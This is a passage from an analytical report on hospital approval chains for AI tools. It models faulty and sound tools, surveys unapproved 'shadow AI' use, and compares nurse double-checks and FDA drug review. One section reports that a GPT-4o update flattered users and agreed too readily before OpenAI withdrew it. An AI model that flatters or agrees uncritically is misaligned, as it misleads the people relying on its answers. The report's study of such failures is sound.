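| Tools with an in-remit fault | 200 | 26 | 13 | 0 |
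| Tools with a gap fault | 100 | 59 | 118 | 177 |
| Share of tools in use that are faulty | 30% | 17% | 24% | 30% |

If suppliers' redesigns move half the faults into the gaps between reviewers, 118 tools with gap faults enter use, compared with 100 if the organisation had no gates and suppliers had no reason to redesign. In that case, 24% of approved tools are faulty. If all the faults move, 30% are faulty, the same share as among the proposals. Fewer faulty tools are then in use than with no gates, but only because fewer tools are in use overall.

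Suppliers could also respond to a refusal by repairing the fault. If they repaired the same 100 tools, 13% of the approved pool would be faulty, compared with 17% when suppliers don't respond to the gates at all. If they repaired some of the 100 and disguised the rest, the faulty share would exceed 17% once more than about 36% were disguised. The incentive argument for vetoes, that strict screening encourages inventors to propose sound projects, therefore depends on whether the screening rewards repair or disguise. A supplier is more likely to repair a tool when the reviewing team explains what harm it fears than when the team returns a form because one answer was wrong.

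### What this looks like with AI

Suppose an AI assistant uses a worker's own emails and files to answer questions. The privacy team confirms that the organisation may lawfully process the data, and the security team confirms that the platform is sound. The assistant may still include material from a draft that someone meant to keep private in a routine summary, which a colleague then forwards. Both approvals were proper, and the leak comes from combining lawful access with a secure platform.

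A case from early 2026 comes close to this. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, was summarising emails in users' drafts and sent folders even when they were labelled confidential. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that customers had correctly configured the rules that should have blocked this. GMX reported that a notice on a support dashboard for NHS workers in England blamed a "code issue", and that the NHS said the fault had not exposed patient information. Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* notes that Microsoft had promoted the assistant as secure for workplaces. Microsoft maintained that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see.

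The case fits the argument imperfectly. A coding error is a failed component, whereas no component failed in the English reactor, and no outsider is known to have read the emails. But a customer's privacy team could have confirmed that the labels existed, and its security team could have confirmed that the blocking rules were on, without either team finding the fault. To find it, someone would have had to test the whole system by putting a labelled email in the sent folder and asking the assistant to summarise it.

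Tools also change after approval. Leveson describes accidents in which one part of a system changed and the others did not. The Ariane 5 rocket reused Ariane 4's guidance software but flew a different path, and it was lost on its first flight. Similarly, pacemaker designers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying still in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began to fit pacemakers in children.

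In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company withdrew it. Some 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's standard tests had looked good and a small trial group had seemed to like the new version, according to its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests that decided the release measured it.

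OpenAI's checks therefore had one gap, and its customers' checks had another. Willison (2025), a software developer, points out that GPT-4o had already had five major updates since its launch. An organisation that approved ChatGPT when the model first appeared would by then have used six versions of it under one approval. Something similar can happen with software that nobody thinks of as AI. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that Microsoft began gradually adding Copilot Chat to its existing office programs in September 2025, long after many customers would have approved them.

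Staff can also change how they use a tool. The safety case for the letter program relies on the consultant reading and correcting each draft. After two hundred good letters, a consultant with a full clinic may sign the next one unread. No team at the approval stage can check how carefully someone will be reading a year later. Leveson reports that precautions against human error often decay as people find quicker ways to work, and that studies have found operators modifying their instructions even in nuclear power plants. The evidence here is more general than for the Copilot and ChatGPT cases and will likely remain so, because a letter signed unread looks the same in the file as a checked one.

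### A board that looks across the remits

A supporter of approval chains can reply that organisations already have people whose job is to consider the whole, on an ethics committee or an architecture board. Suppose the example with five specialist gates gains a sixth, a board that catches 80% of gap faults and, like the other teams, wrongly refuses 10% of everything else. The faulty share of approved tools falls from 17% to 9%. If the board caught only 40% of gap faults, the share would still fall to about 14%. Sending every tool through all five specialist gates a second time would achieve about the same as the 40% board, if the teams made fresh mistakes on the second round, but it would lose 169 more sound tools, compared with 41 for the board. A board that catches only 10% of gap faults leaves the faulty share at 17%, because it refuses a tenth of everything, including 41 sound tools.

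How well a real board does depends first on what it sees. NASA's flight review had the authority to look at everything, but it failed because it relied on the project groups' conclusions. A board that reads five signed summaries is in much the same position. It needs to see the tool running with the hospital's own records and settings, and to see the conditions each team has set.

The board must also be able to refuse. NASA's safety staff depended on the programme they supervised for money and authority. The Columbia investigators recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and any waivers of them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one board member told reporters, according to the journalist Warwick. Thompson likewise wants organisations to name people who must monitor how the organisation itself works and who can be blamed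 if they do not. He wants them to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two conflict, because the best knowledge often comes from colleagues inside the organisation. Because these overseers keep watching, they could also deal with tools that change after approval, which a board that meets once cannot.

A separate AI board can create new gaps. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, interviewed technology officials in several federal agencies about how to govern AI. The officials agreed that agencies should add to their existing processes rather than replace them, and that separate structures might open unintended gaps if the processes did not match. A new board helps if the other teams send it what they have found. If it only adds its own form about bias and transparency, it becomes another specialist reviewer.

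In an English hospital, the clinical safety officer comes closest to looking across the teams' remits, because the hazard log should include any way the tool could hurt a patient, whichever team's decision causes it. An officer who knew about the one-day deletion rule could record it as a hazard and ask for a longer period. But the officer has no particular reason to look for confidential emails in a summary, and manufacturers and hospital staff told NHS England in 2025 that the standards the officer follows were weak on complex interactions between systems. A hospital could also collect every assessment NHS England requested in its July 2026 letter without anyone reading them side by side.

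## The case that long chains favour experienced suppliers and push staff to unapproved tools

An extra board, like any extra gate, gives suppliers more questions to answer and makes staff wait longer. The figures for five specialist gates leave out these burdens because they are based on the assumptions that every supplier has the resources to apply and that nobody uses a refused tool. Critics of long approval chains dispute both assumptions. They think long chains favour suppliers who already know the process, and that staff who cannot get an approved tool will use an unapproved one.

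### How reasonable safeguards pile up

These critics mostly write about American government rather than hospitals. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Jennifer Pahlka (2024) writes that the federal information security law offers about 300 controls so that a competent team can choose the ones its system needs, but agencies routinely make teams implement all 300 before launch. That adds months, sometimes years, and takes time away from testing, which would do more for security.

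Pahlka attributes this to the required sign-offs. Even a simple website needs approval from several layers of managers, most of whom cannot tell which controls matter. A compliance officer who insists on all 300 controls risks nothing, while one who accepts 260 will have to explain the missing 40 if there is a breach. Any one reviewer can impose the full set by refusing to accept a smaller one.

Pahlka expects AI safeguards to harden in the same way, as each office interprets the guidance from above more strictly. President Biden's 2023 executive order asked agencies to consult the public, study effects on different groups, and let people opt out of AI or appeal against its decisions. Read literally, those duties seemed to cover the machines that have read handwritten addresses for the Postal Service since the 1960s. Federal rule-making with public comment takes four years on average, and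 she thinks an AI tool would be out of date after four months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody can now check most of this forecast. But she reports that as guidance on AI began to appear, an official told health researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out ordinary data analysis.

*The Procedure Fetish*, by the law professor Nicholas Bagley (2019), explains why several procedures can cause more delay than the work in each one would suggest. Every step needs attention from the same few busy managers, so every step creates another queue. Bagley also points out that some gatekeepers can stop things but hardly ever start them. The White House office that reviews federal regulations has about four dozen staff, who examine between 415 and 831 significant measures a year. It can reject any of them but has little power to make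 an agency act. Similarly, a hospital's privacy team can refuse the letter-drafting tool, but finding a better one is not its job.

Researchers dispute how much procedure slows government down. Jason and Susan Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades and concluded that procedure had not frozen rule-making, because agencies kept issuing many rules quickly. Bagley replies that the count mixes routine rules with important ones, and that agencies may issue several weak rules in place of one strong one. A count of approved AI tools would have the same defect, since a hospital could approve more every year while losing the ones that would help patients most. Bagley's complaint concerns procedures that the law imposes on agencies. He expects any large organisation to adopt some procedures of its own to coordinate work and hold people to account, and an approval chain contains both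 legally required and self-imposed steps.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, calls the result a "vetocracy", or rule by veto. He argues that Americans on both left and right have distrusted government since the 1960s and have kept adding constraints on it. Federal purchasing rules now run to hundreds of pages. Some respond to old corruption scandals, others promote small or minority-owned businesses, and a losing bidder can challenge the decision. Fukuyama wants to remove many of these veto points and find new ways to hold whoever receives the authority accountable. He offers no test for which ones to remove. That choice is the hard part for a hospital, because dropping a duplicate form is very different from dropping the clinical safety officer. Pahlka accepts that AI in government needs constraints, but she thinks agencies should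 worry more about whether their staff have the skill to use it well.

### Several owners of one car park

Even modest demands from separate teams can add up to a prohibitive one. Michael Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* describes how a resource can go unused because too many people can block it, the reverse of the familiar problem in which too many people use a shared resource, such as a fishery. Heller developed the idea to explain why Moscow buildings stood empty in the 1990s while traders sold from kiosks in the street outside. Anyone who wanted a building needed permission from several bodies.

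Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, model this as a car park. Drivers will pay P = a − bQ to park, where Q is the number of cars and a and b are constants. If parking is free, a/b cars come and the crowding destroys the benefit of parking. A single owner earns the most by charging a/2, which halves the number of cars. Buchanan and Yoon treat this as the efficient result.

Now suppose that two people each have the right to exclude cars. One sells green permits, the other sells red ones, and every driver needs both. The first owner chooses a price P₁ to maximise her income, P₁(a − P₁ − P₂)/b, and her best choice is

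P₁ = (a − P₂)/2.

The second owner reasons in the same way, so each charges a/3. A driver pays 2a/3 in total, and only a third of a/b cars park. With n owners, each charges a/(n + 1), and the number of cars is

Q = (a/b)/(n + 1).

If 100 cars would come if passage were free, one owner admits 50, two owners admit 33 and five admit 17. The five owners together earn 56% of what one owner would. An owner who raises her price drives away cars that would have paid the others too, and she ignores their loss. They would all gain by agreeing on a single price, but in the model they cannot.

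In an approval chain, paperwork and waiting take the place of the parking fee. A privacy team that asks for one more document loses little if the supplier gives up, because the loss falls on the consultant and the patients. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a chain rejects sound proposals because reviewers make mistakes, whereas in the car park example use falls even if nobody misjudges anything.

Buchanan and Yoon apply the idea to housing permits but warn that it only partly fits officials, who do not usually try to maximise income and may be legally allowed to refuse only for good reason. On the other hand, two owners could merge their permits and share the gain, whereas an official with strong convictions may have no interest in such a deal. Buchanan and Yoon also concede that environmental authorities have blocked some harmful developments as well as some good ones. Their model cannot weigh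 one against the other because every car in it is equally harmless, so it can explain why tools go unused but not whether those tools were dangerous.

### Which suppliers get through

Preparing a safety file costs a supplier about the same whether it has one customer or fifty, so a supplier with fifty can spread the cost and reuse the answers. Knowing how reviewers read the answers helps too. Pahlka tells of Jack Cable, who beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws and then applied for a job there. Personnel staff rejected him at the first screening because his CV listed programming tools instead of the phrases in the job description. The Pentagon hired him only after increasingly senior officials intervened. Reformers designed the hiring rules to stop favouritism, but Pahlka thinks the rules now favour applicants with someone on the inside to guide them. Bagley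 makes a similar point about lobbying, where well-organised groups often use procedures better than the public does because using them takes time and resources, though he leaves open whether this always happens.

A small advantage at each gate grows along the chain. Suppose that, in the example with five specialist gates, half the proposals come from experienced suppliers and half from newcomers, and that both groups make faulty tools equally often. Because newcomers fill in the forms less well, each team refuses 20% of their sound tools but only 5% of the experienced suppliers'. A sound tool from an experienced supplier is then about 1.2 times as likely as a newcomer's to pass one gate, and 2.4 times as likely to pass all five. Experienced suppliers end up with 70% of the approved tools. But 17% of their approved tools are faulty, against 18% of the newcomers', so the shift towards experienced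 suppliers makes the hospital's purchases hardly any safer.

Economists have argued about lost products for longer in medicine, where Sam Peltzman claimed in 1973 that stricter rules had cut the number of new drugs. More recent evidence on which firms lose out comes from Jennifer Kao and Sukhun Kang's study of clinical trials under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. According to findings quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, affected firms started fewer trials, enrolled fewer patients and used fewer sites. They also formed fewer new partnerships, while collaborations with existing partners rose modestly. Younger firms drove the decline in collaborations, and a firm's size made little difference. If the same holds for AI suppliers, experience and contacts matter more than money. These findings are about selection and don't show whether the trials that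 went ahead were any safer.

### When good paperwork means a good product

A defender of approval chains can argue that good paperwork is a sign of a good product. A supplier that has tested its software carefully already has most of a safety case, while one that hasn't must either run the tests or make something up. Bagley cites the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, who applied this reasoning to courts in 2006. An agency will take the trouble to justify a regulation thoroughly only if it values the regulation highly, so judges can learn something from the effort even if they can't follow the science.

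The paperwork is a useful signal of safety only if a safe product makes it easier to produce. That is plausible if the hospital asks for the tool's error rates on recorded consultations, including those with patients who have strong regional accents. It is much less plausible if the form accepts a "yes" or a link to a certificate, because a careless supplier can give the same answer or pay a consultant to write it.

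Whether favouring experienced suppliers does any good therefore depends on the kind of evidence the gates reward. In the example, suppose that experienced suppliers' proposals are faulty 20% of the time and newcomers' 40%. The faulty share of the approved pool then falls from 17% to about 15%. If newcomers are more careful and the two rates are swapped, it rises to about 20%. Either is possible with AI, where a newcomer may be a specialist firm that has tested one product for years, and an experienced supplier may have added a language model to an old product last month.

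### Staff who do not wait

In April 2025 NHS England wrote to doctors to promote ambient scribes and set minimum standards for them. On 9 June its national chief clinical information officer wrote again because scribes that failed the standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to an extract in Newsio (2025). Many of the suppliers approaching NHS organisations had not met basic governance standards, Tech Monitor reports. The letter placed liability for using a non-compliant scribe on the local trust, the practice or the individual clinician, according to Patient Safety Learning (2025).

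The letter is good evidence that clinicians were using these scribes, but weak evidence of why. A scribe can fail a national standard and still have local approval, for example if a practice bought it from a salesperson without asking for the documents. According to SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, the standards in 2025 also required device registration for any scribe that summarised consultations. After the MHRA's July 2026 decision, some scribes that broke that rule would comply without any software changes.

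The Royal College of Physicians surveyed its members about AI tools in June 2025, and Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports survey results from general practice. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical software, surveyed American hospital staff, and the consultancy KPMG (2025) surveyed Canadian public servants.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Physicians | 305 UK physicians | 69% used personal ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions, and 21% used a personal ambient scribe |
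| Nuffield Trust | 2,108 UK GPs | 15% used AI tools they had obtained themselves, including 4% who also used their practice's tools |
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 US clinicians and administrators | Nearly 20% had used an unauthorised AI tool, and 10% had used one in direct patient care |
| KPMG | 349 Canadian public servants | 48% used AI at work, and half of those relied on public tools |

Of these figures, the physicians' 69% is the least reliable guide to the whole profession. The college emailed 18,808 members, and about 210 reported using a personal chatbot. People who already use AI are more likely to answer questions about it. The college took the result as a sign that the NHS is too slow to provide approved tools, but it did not ask respondents for their reasons. The GPs' figure comes from a much larger sample, but it covers who supplied the tool, not whether anyone approved it, and a GP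 who owns the practice may be the person who approves its tools.

Many GPs had no approval process to bypass. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that 95% had no formal training and that employers gave little guidance. In the Nuffield Trust's discussion groups, GPs said that some regional health boards forbid all AI while others encourage staff to try it. Staff can easily ignore a ban that comes without an approved alternative, but that is a different problem from a long approval chain.

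Wolters Kluwer asked people why they used unauthorised tools, but only about 100 of its 518 respondents had used one. About half of those users wanted a faster workflow. One in three had no approved tool or found that the approved ones lacked functions they wanted, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists, and 26% of the clinicians were curious or experimenting. HMP Global Learning Network reports that nearly 40% of administrators, but only 27% of clinicians, mentioned better functions or the lack of an approved option. Of these reasons, only the lack of an approved tool clearly suggests that the approval chain is a cause, and sometimes there may be no approved tool because nobody proposed one. Slow approval could therefore explain at most about a third of this unapproved use, unless some of the people who wanted a faster workflow were also waiting for an approved tool.

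Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed written answers from 357 Swedish physicians who used AI, collected between December 2023 and January 2024. The researchers had not planned to study unapproved tools, but noticed while sorting the answers that most of the tools were general chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, on personal accounts. Doctors asked for second opinions on rare diagnoses and turned radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. Some were simply curious, and several had programmed their own tools. The researchers conclude that doctors were making up for gaps in official systems, which supports this case. However, none of the answers they quote mentions a tool that reviewers had refused or delayed, and no doctor said whether they wanted formal approval for a better one.

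Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, comes closer to linking unapproved use with the supply of approved tools. ITIF (2026) reports that over 70% of public servants use AI. Where approved tools and guidance were scarce, 64% of enthusiastic users logged in with personal accounts at work, and 70% used AI without telling their manager, according to Kiteworks' *U.K. Government AI Adoption*. Those figures need a comparison with places where approved tools were plentiful, and scarcity can come from a small budget as easily as from slow approvals. Thomson Reuters offers a reasonable but unmeasured explanation for unapproved use, that government approval cycles are long while anyone can open a consumer chatbot at once.

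Convenience alone can produce plenty of unapproved use. Microsoft, which sells workplace AI, found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and that 51% did so every week. Many of them must work for companies with far shorter approval processes than a hospital's six gates. Showing that long chains add to unapproved use would require comparing similar organisations with longer and shorter chains.

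### Features that arrive in an update

Staff can also use unapproved AI without deciding to. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* warns that government workers may not realise that a grammar checker or report editor can send sensitive data to an unvetted outside service. Copilot Chat reached many of Microsoft's customers in an update. In these cases nobody proposes the tool, so the approval chain never starts.

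Shortening the chain would not help here, because these features never go through it. NHS England does address its scribe guidance to organisations that want to use a new function of an existing product, as well as to those adopting a new product. That works if the function stays off until the hospital has reviewed it. If updates added 100 features alongside the tools that passed the five gates, and 30% of those features were faulty, the same rate as in the original proposals, the faulty share of everything in use would rise from 17% to 19%.

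### Refused tools that stay in use

The five specialist gates reject 501 of the 1,000 proposals. About 215 of these (43%) are faulty, compared with 17% of the approved proposals. If staff use some of the rejected tools anyway, those tools are more likely to be faulty than the approved ones.

| Share of refused tools that staff use anyway | Tools in use | Faulty tools in use | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
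| None | 499 | 85 | 17% |
| One fifth | 599 | 128 | 21% |
| Two fifths | 699 | 171 | 24% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

If staff use two fifths of the refused tools, the number of faulty tools in use rises from 85 to 171. The gates still keep 129 faulty tools out of use, compared with 215 if staff obeyed every refusal. An auditor who checks only approved tools will find that 17% are faulty and will miss the 86 faulty tools that staff use without approval.

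The figure of two fifths is a guess. Surveys cannot improve on it because they count people, not tools, and many respondents use a general chatbot rather than the product their employer refused. The result also depends on which refused tools staff choose. If staff notice some of the faults, and use two fifths of the sound tools that were refused but only one fifth of the faulty ones, the faulty share is about 20%.

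But a sound tool can become unsafe when staff use it without approval. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a personal chatbot account creates a privacy risk that a hospital contract and access controls could have reduced. If unapproved use made all these sound tools unsafe, 41% of the tools in use would be faulty.

Delay can do similar damage even when the reviewers eventually approve a tool. If six sequential reviews take eighteen weeks, a consultant who drafts letters with a personal AI account in the meantime does so without any safeguards, and the approval file will contain no record of those letters.

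## Whether reviewers in a chain check less carefully

The case for adding vetoes assumes that people review as carefully in a chain as they would alone. But a privacy officer who knows that five other teams will look at a tool may skim the file, and the other teams may do the same. If this reviewer reliance is strong, an extra reviewer with a veto still delays tools and rejects some sound ones, but adds little protection.

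### Judging pictures in pairs

*Context and Aggregation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest experiment to an approval chain. It recruited 176 people through a Danish university laboratory, 107 for a first experiment and 69 for a second. Each picture showed a red circle on a line, and the circle's size and position together determined whether the picture was good or bad. Participants had to learn this rule by trial and error. They practised alone on 100 pictures and then judged 200 more for money.

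Eighteen people carried on alone, and the rest worked in anonymous pairs who could not talk. In 31 pairs both members had to accept a picture, which makes a chain of two. The same person always went first in 16 of these pairs, and the order varied at random in the other 15. In the remaining 48 pairs, one member's acceptance was enough. Accepting a good picture earned a point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and rejecting a picture earned nothing. Participants did not find out whether a picture they rejected had been good.

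These are the results for the last 50 pictures, when people had done most of their learning.

| | Working alone | Chain, fixed order | Chain, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad pictures rejected | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| Good pictures rejected | 15% | 29% | 26% |
| Correct decisions | 87% | 82% | 83% |
| Share of accepted pictures that were bad | 12% | 10% | 10% |

The chains stopped more bad pictures than a lone reviewer did. But they also rejected nearly twice as many good ones, so the pictures they accepted were only slightly better.

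Reviewers in chains were more lenient than people working alone, as Sah and Stiglitz had predicted. But the reviewers were also worse at telling good pictures from bad ones, which makes both kinds of error more common. This decline was about a quarter smaller when the order varied, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

*Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, an earlier draft by Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien, attributed less careful checking in chains to free-riding by people who knew their place in the chain. In the draft's figures for all 200 pictures, lone reviewers rejected 82% of the bad pictures they saw, compared with 70% for reviewers in a fixed-order chain and 76% in a random-order one. Those figures exaggerate the drop in effort, because a second reviewer sees only the bad pictures that the first failed to reject. The draft's predictions imply that a second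 reviewer making full effort would catch only about 68% of them.

The published version gives more weight to poor feedback as an explanation. A reviewer who accepts a picture learns nothing if their partner rejects it, and a second reviewer sees few obviously bad pictures to learn from. Consistent with this, people working alone improved more. They were right on 83% of all 200 pictures and 87% of the last 50, while fixed-order chains were right on 81% and 82%. People also seem to have judged less well in pairs where each member earned points only for their own acceptances, and so had no reason to leave the work to a partner. Free-riding may still have contributed.

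Hospital reviewers get much less feedback than the participants in the experiment did. A fault in an approved tool may be found only a year later, in another department. Reviewers could therefore judge poorly without being lazy. The experiment cannot show how much the lack of feedback affects their judgment, because it lasted about an hour and had pairs of strangers judge abstract shapes. Both members of a pair also looked for the same thing, whereas hospital teams look for different faults.

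### Treating other people's votes as evidence

A careful reviewer may also approve a tool against their own judgement because everyone else has approved it. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows how this can happen in a model of a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty, so a strategic juror decides how to vote by assuming that they have. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset and that each juror reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time. If 11 others have honestly voted guilty, a juror whose own reading points to innocence should still put the odds of guilt at about 4,800 to one, and so should vote guilty.

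If every juror reasons like this, each guilty vote carries much less information. Suppose jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. A strategic jury of two then convicts 9% of innocent defendants, a jury of five convicts 18%, and a jury of twelve convicts 21%. If all twelve voted on their own reading alone, they would convict about one innocent defendant in two million. Under unanimity, the strategic jury of five also acquits 49% of guilty defendants, while a majority vote among the same five would convict 16% of the innocent and acquit 16% of the guilty. In an approval chain, approving a faulty tool is the equivalent of convicting an innocent defendant.

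*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that real jurors talk to one another, and that a split jury can lead to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. Jurors who share what they think before they vote don't have to infer one another's views from the votes. If they also want much the same outcome, they can vote honestly, and unanimity protects the innocent again. But in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen remarks that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

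Hospital teams that pass on only a signature are like the silent jury, while teams that pass on their findings are more like Coughlan's. Few privacy officers work out what everyone else's approval would imply, but a reviewer can still think "if it were dangerous, somebody would have said so."

### Two signatures for one check

Swank and Visser (2006), in *The Consequences of Endogenizing Information*, consider reviewers who can choose not to examine a project. In their model, two people review the project in turn and both must approve it. Examining it takes effort, and each reviewer wants a reputation for good judgement. An able reviewer who examines the project always sees whether it is good, while a poor one does no better than chance. Two able reviewers therefore never disagree, so a disagreement makes both look less able. If each starts with a 60% chance of being able, that chance falls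 to 38% for a second reviewer who contradicts the first and rises to 71% for one who agrees.

A second reviewer who cares enough about reputation will agree with the first whatever the evidence shows, and so has no reason to examine it. The first reviewer can foresee this. Unless the first is clearly more able, they do better to pass the project on unexamined, so that the second has nobody to copy and must do the work. In both cases the organisation collects two signatures, but only one person has checked the project. Oddly, a less able first reviewer can improve the chain, because the second has less reason to copy them.

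Swank and Visser suggest that this might explain why some organisations do without a second review. A typical Dutch literary publisher gives a manuscript to a second editor if the first one likes it. At a Dutch bank, a single analyst judges a standard loan, and the next step is only to check that the analyst had the authority to approve it. The model fits these examples if analysts care more about their reputations than editors do.

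Hospital reviewers probably have different concerns about their reputation, because approving a tool brings them more risk than credit, as Gilbert and colleagues observed of information governance staff. Contradicting an earlier approval may therefore make a reviewer look prudent, which weakens the motive to copy that approval. But the same incentive could lead a busy reviewer to refuse a tool without reading the file.

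### When a second nurse checks the dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works through the order without knowing what the first one found. In a primed check, the first nurse shares something beforehand, such as the name of the drug.

In 2016, researchers shadowed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of the 3,563, or 1%. For 93%, they did a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second. They did an incomplete check, or none, for the rest. Doses with a second check had 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 per 100 for the others. Apart from timing, the researchers counted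 any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Each check took the second nurse about six minutes, which adds up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

The results were better when nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on about a quarter of the doses that did not require it, and these doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. A nurse who asks for help with a particular dose may get a more attentive check than one who is following a rule, but the researchers did not assign checks at random, so the doses may have differed in other ways.

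Independent checks were too rare in Sydney to show whether they work. In a separate simulation with planted errors, 7 of the 21 pairs of nurses required to double-check found the errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs not required to. This suggests that a second check can help, although most pairs required to do one still missed the errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviews 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Only one of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients.

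Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found that nurses skip or weaken checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague, and a belief that the check is unnecessary. They also warn that responsibility can shift between the two checkers, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing and interviewing staff in children's units, describes primed checks as a way to satisfy the requirement for two signatures. One nurse asked why a familiar dose needed the whole process again: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Repetition and lack of time therefore weaken checks, as does reliance on a colleague.

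Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations. A survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, *Medical error in neonatal units*, seems to conflict with this advice. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units that double-checked no drugs did not report clearly more errors than those that double-checked them all, so the gap may reflect differences in units' willingness to report mistakes.

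Approval chains contain primed checks too. When a supplier fills in the assessment form, the hospital's reviewer reads the supplier's "yes" before examining the evidence. A hospital safety officer who starts from the manufacturer's hazard log instead of the clinic where staff will use the tool is likely to miss hazards the manufacturer missed.

### Specialists and duplicates

In the example with five specialist gates, if each team's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the number of approved tools with faults inside a team's remit doubles from 26 to 52. The faulty share of all approved tools rises from 17% to 21%.

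That calculation assumes careless teams refuse as many sound tools as careful ones. But a team that signs a quarter of its files unread would refuse fewer, while one that judges less well, like the reviewers in the Danish experiment, might refuse more.

| How the teams behave | Faults in remit caught | Other tools refused by each team | Sound tools approved | Faulty tools approved | Faulty share |
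|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 80% | 10% | 413 | 85 | 17% |
| Miss more faults | 60% | 10% | 413 | 112 | 21% |
| Sign a quarter of files unread | 60% | 7.5% | 474 | 126 | 21% |
| Judge less well | 60% | 15% | 311 | 86 | 22% |

The faulty share is almost the same in all three cases of reduced effort, so an auditor who looked only at that share could not tell them apart. But the number of sound tools that staff receive differs by more than 160.

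Duplicate reviewers have more protection to lose when they check less carefully. If five of them make mistakes independently and each one's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the number of faulty tools they let through rises from about 0.1 to about 3. But if four of the five sign without looking, 60 get through.

Specialists also have less reason to rely on one another. A privacy officer knows that the cyber security team won't check the legal basis for processing patients' data, so the officer learns nothing about that basis from the team's approval. This removes most of the strategic juror's reason for ignoring their own evidence. It also weakens the motive to copy in Swank and Visser's model, because a tool can be both secure and unlawful, so a refusal on privacy grounds doesn't make either reviewer look incompetent.

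Specialists can still get poor feedback, have too little time or trust a supplier's answers too readily. They are also likely to rely on each other wherever their responsibilities overlap. For example, the privacy team has reason to ask how often the AI-drafted letters are wrong, but may leave the question to the clinical safety officer. Gap risks could grow in this way even if every team does its main job.

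Nobody seems to have tested this on real approval teams. A group of hospitals could do so by giving teams realistic files, some with planted faults and some sound, so that a team could not score well by refusing everything. Some teams would believe that theirs was the only review, some would expect others to follow, and some would see earlier approvals. The researchers would also vary whether another team was responsible for checking the same things. If teams caught fewer faults only when their responsibilities overlapped, adding a specialist gate would do little to weaken the others. If they caught fewer whenever other teams were involved, every new gate would make the existing teams less careful. A cheaper study would have a fresh reviewer re-examine a random sample of approved files without seeing the original review, although it would miss any fault that both reviewers overlooked.

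## Whether stricter drug review gives safer drugs

Drug regulators have recorded what they refuse, and why, for far longer than hospitals have been reviewing AI tools, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is among the best documented. Its refusals have kept ineffective and harmful drugs off the market, but they have also delayed good drugs by a year or more. Researchers still disagree about whether a slower review would make approved drugs safer.

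### From the laboratory to a decision

A company first tests a new compound on cells and animals. It then needs the FDA's permission to test the compound in people, and the FDA has 30 days to object. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the three phases of human trials that usually follow. Phase I gives rising doses to a few people, generally healthy volunteers, to see whether the drug is safe. Phase II gives it to a small number of patients with the disease, and Phase III to many more. The company then sends its evidence to the FDA, where specialists in medicine, statistics, toxicology and manufacturing each review their own part.

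*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug for one disease. The last column of the table applies the success rates to 1,000 programmes that start Phase I.

| Stage | Programmes that pass | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
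| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

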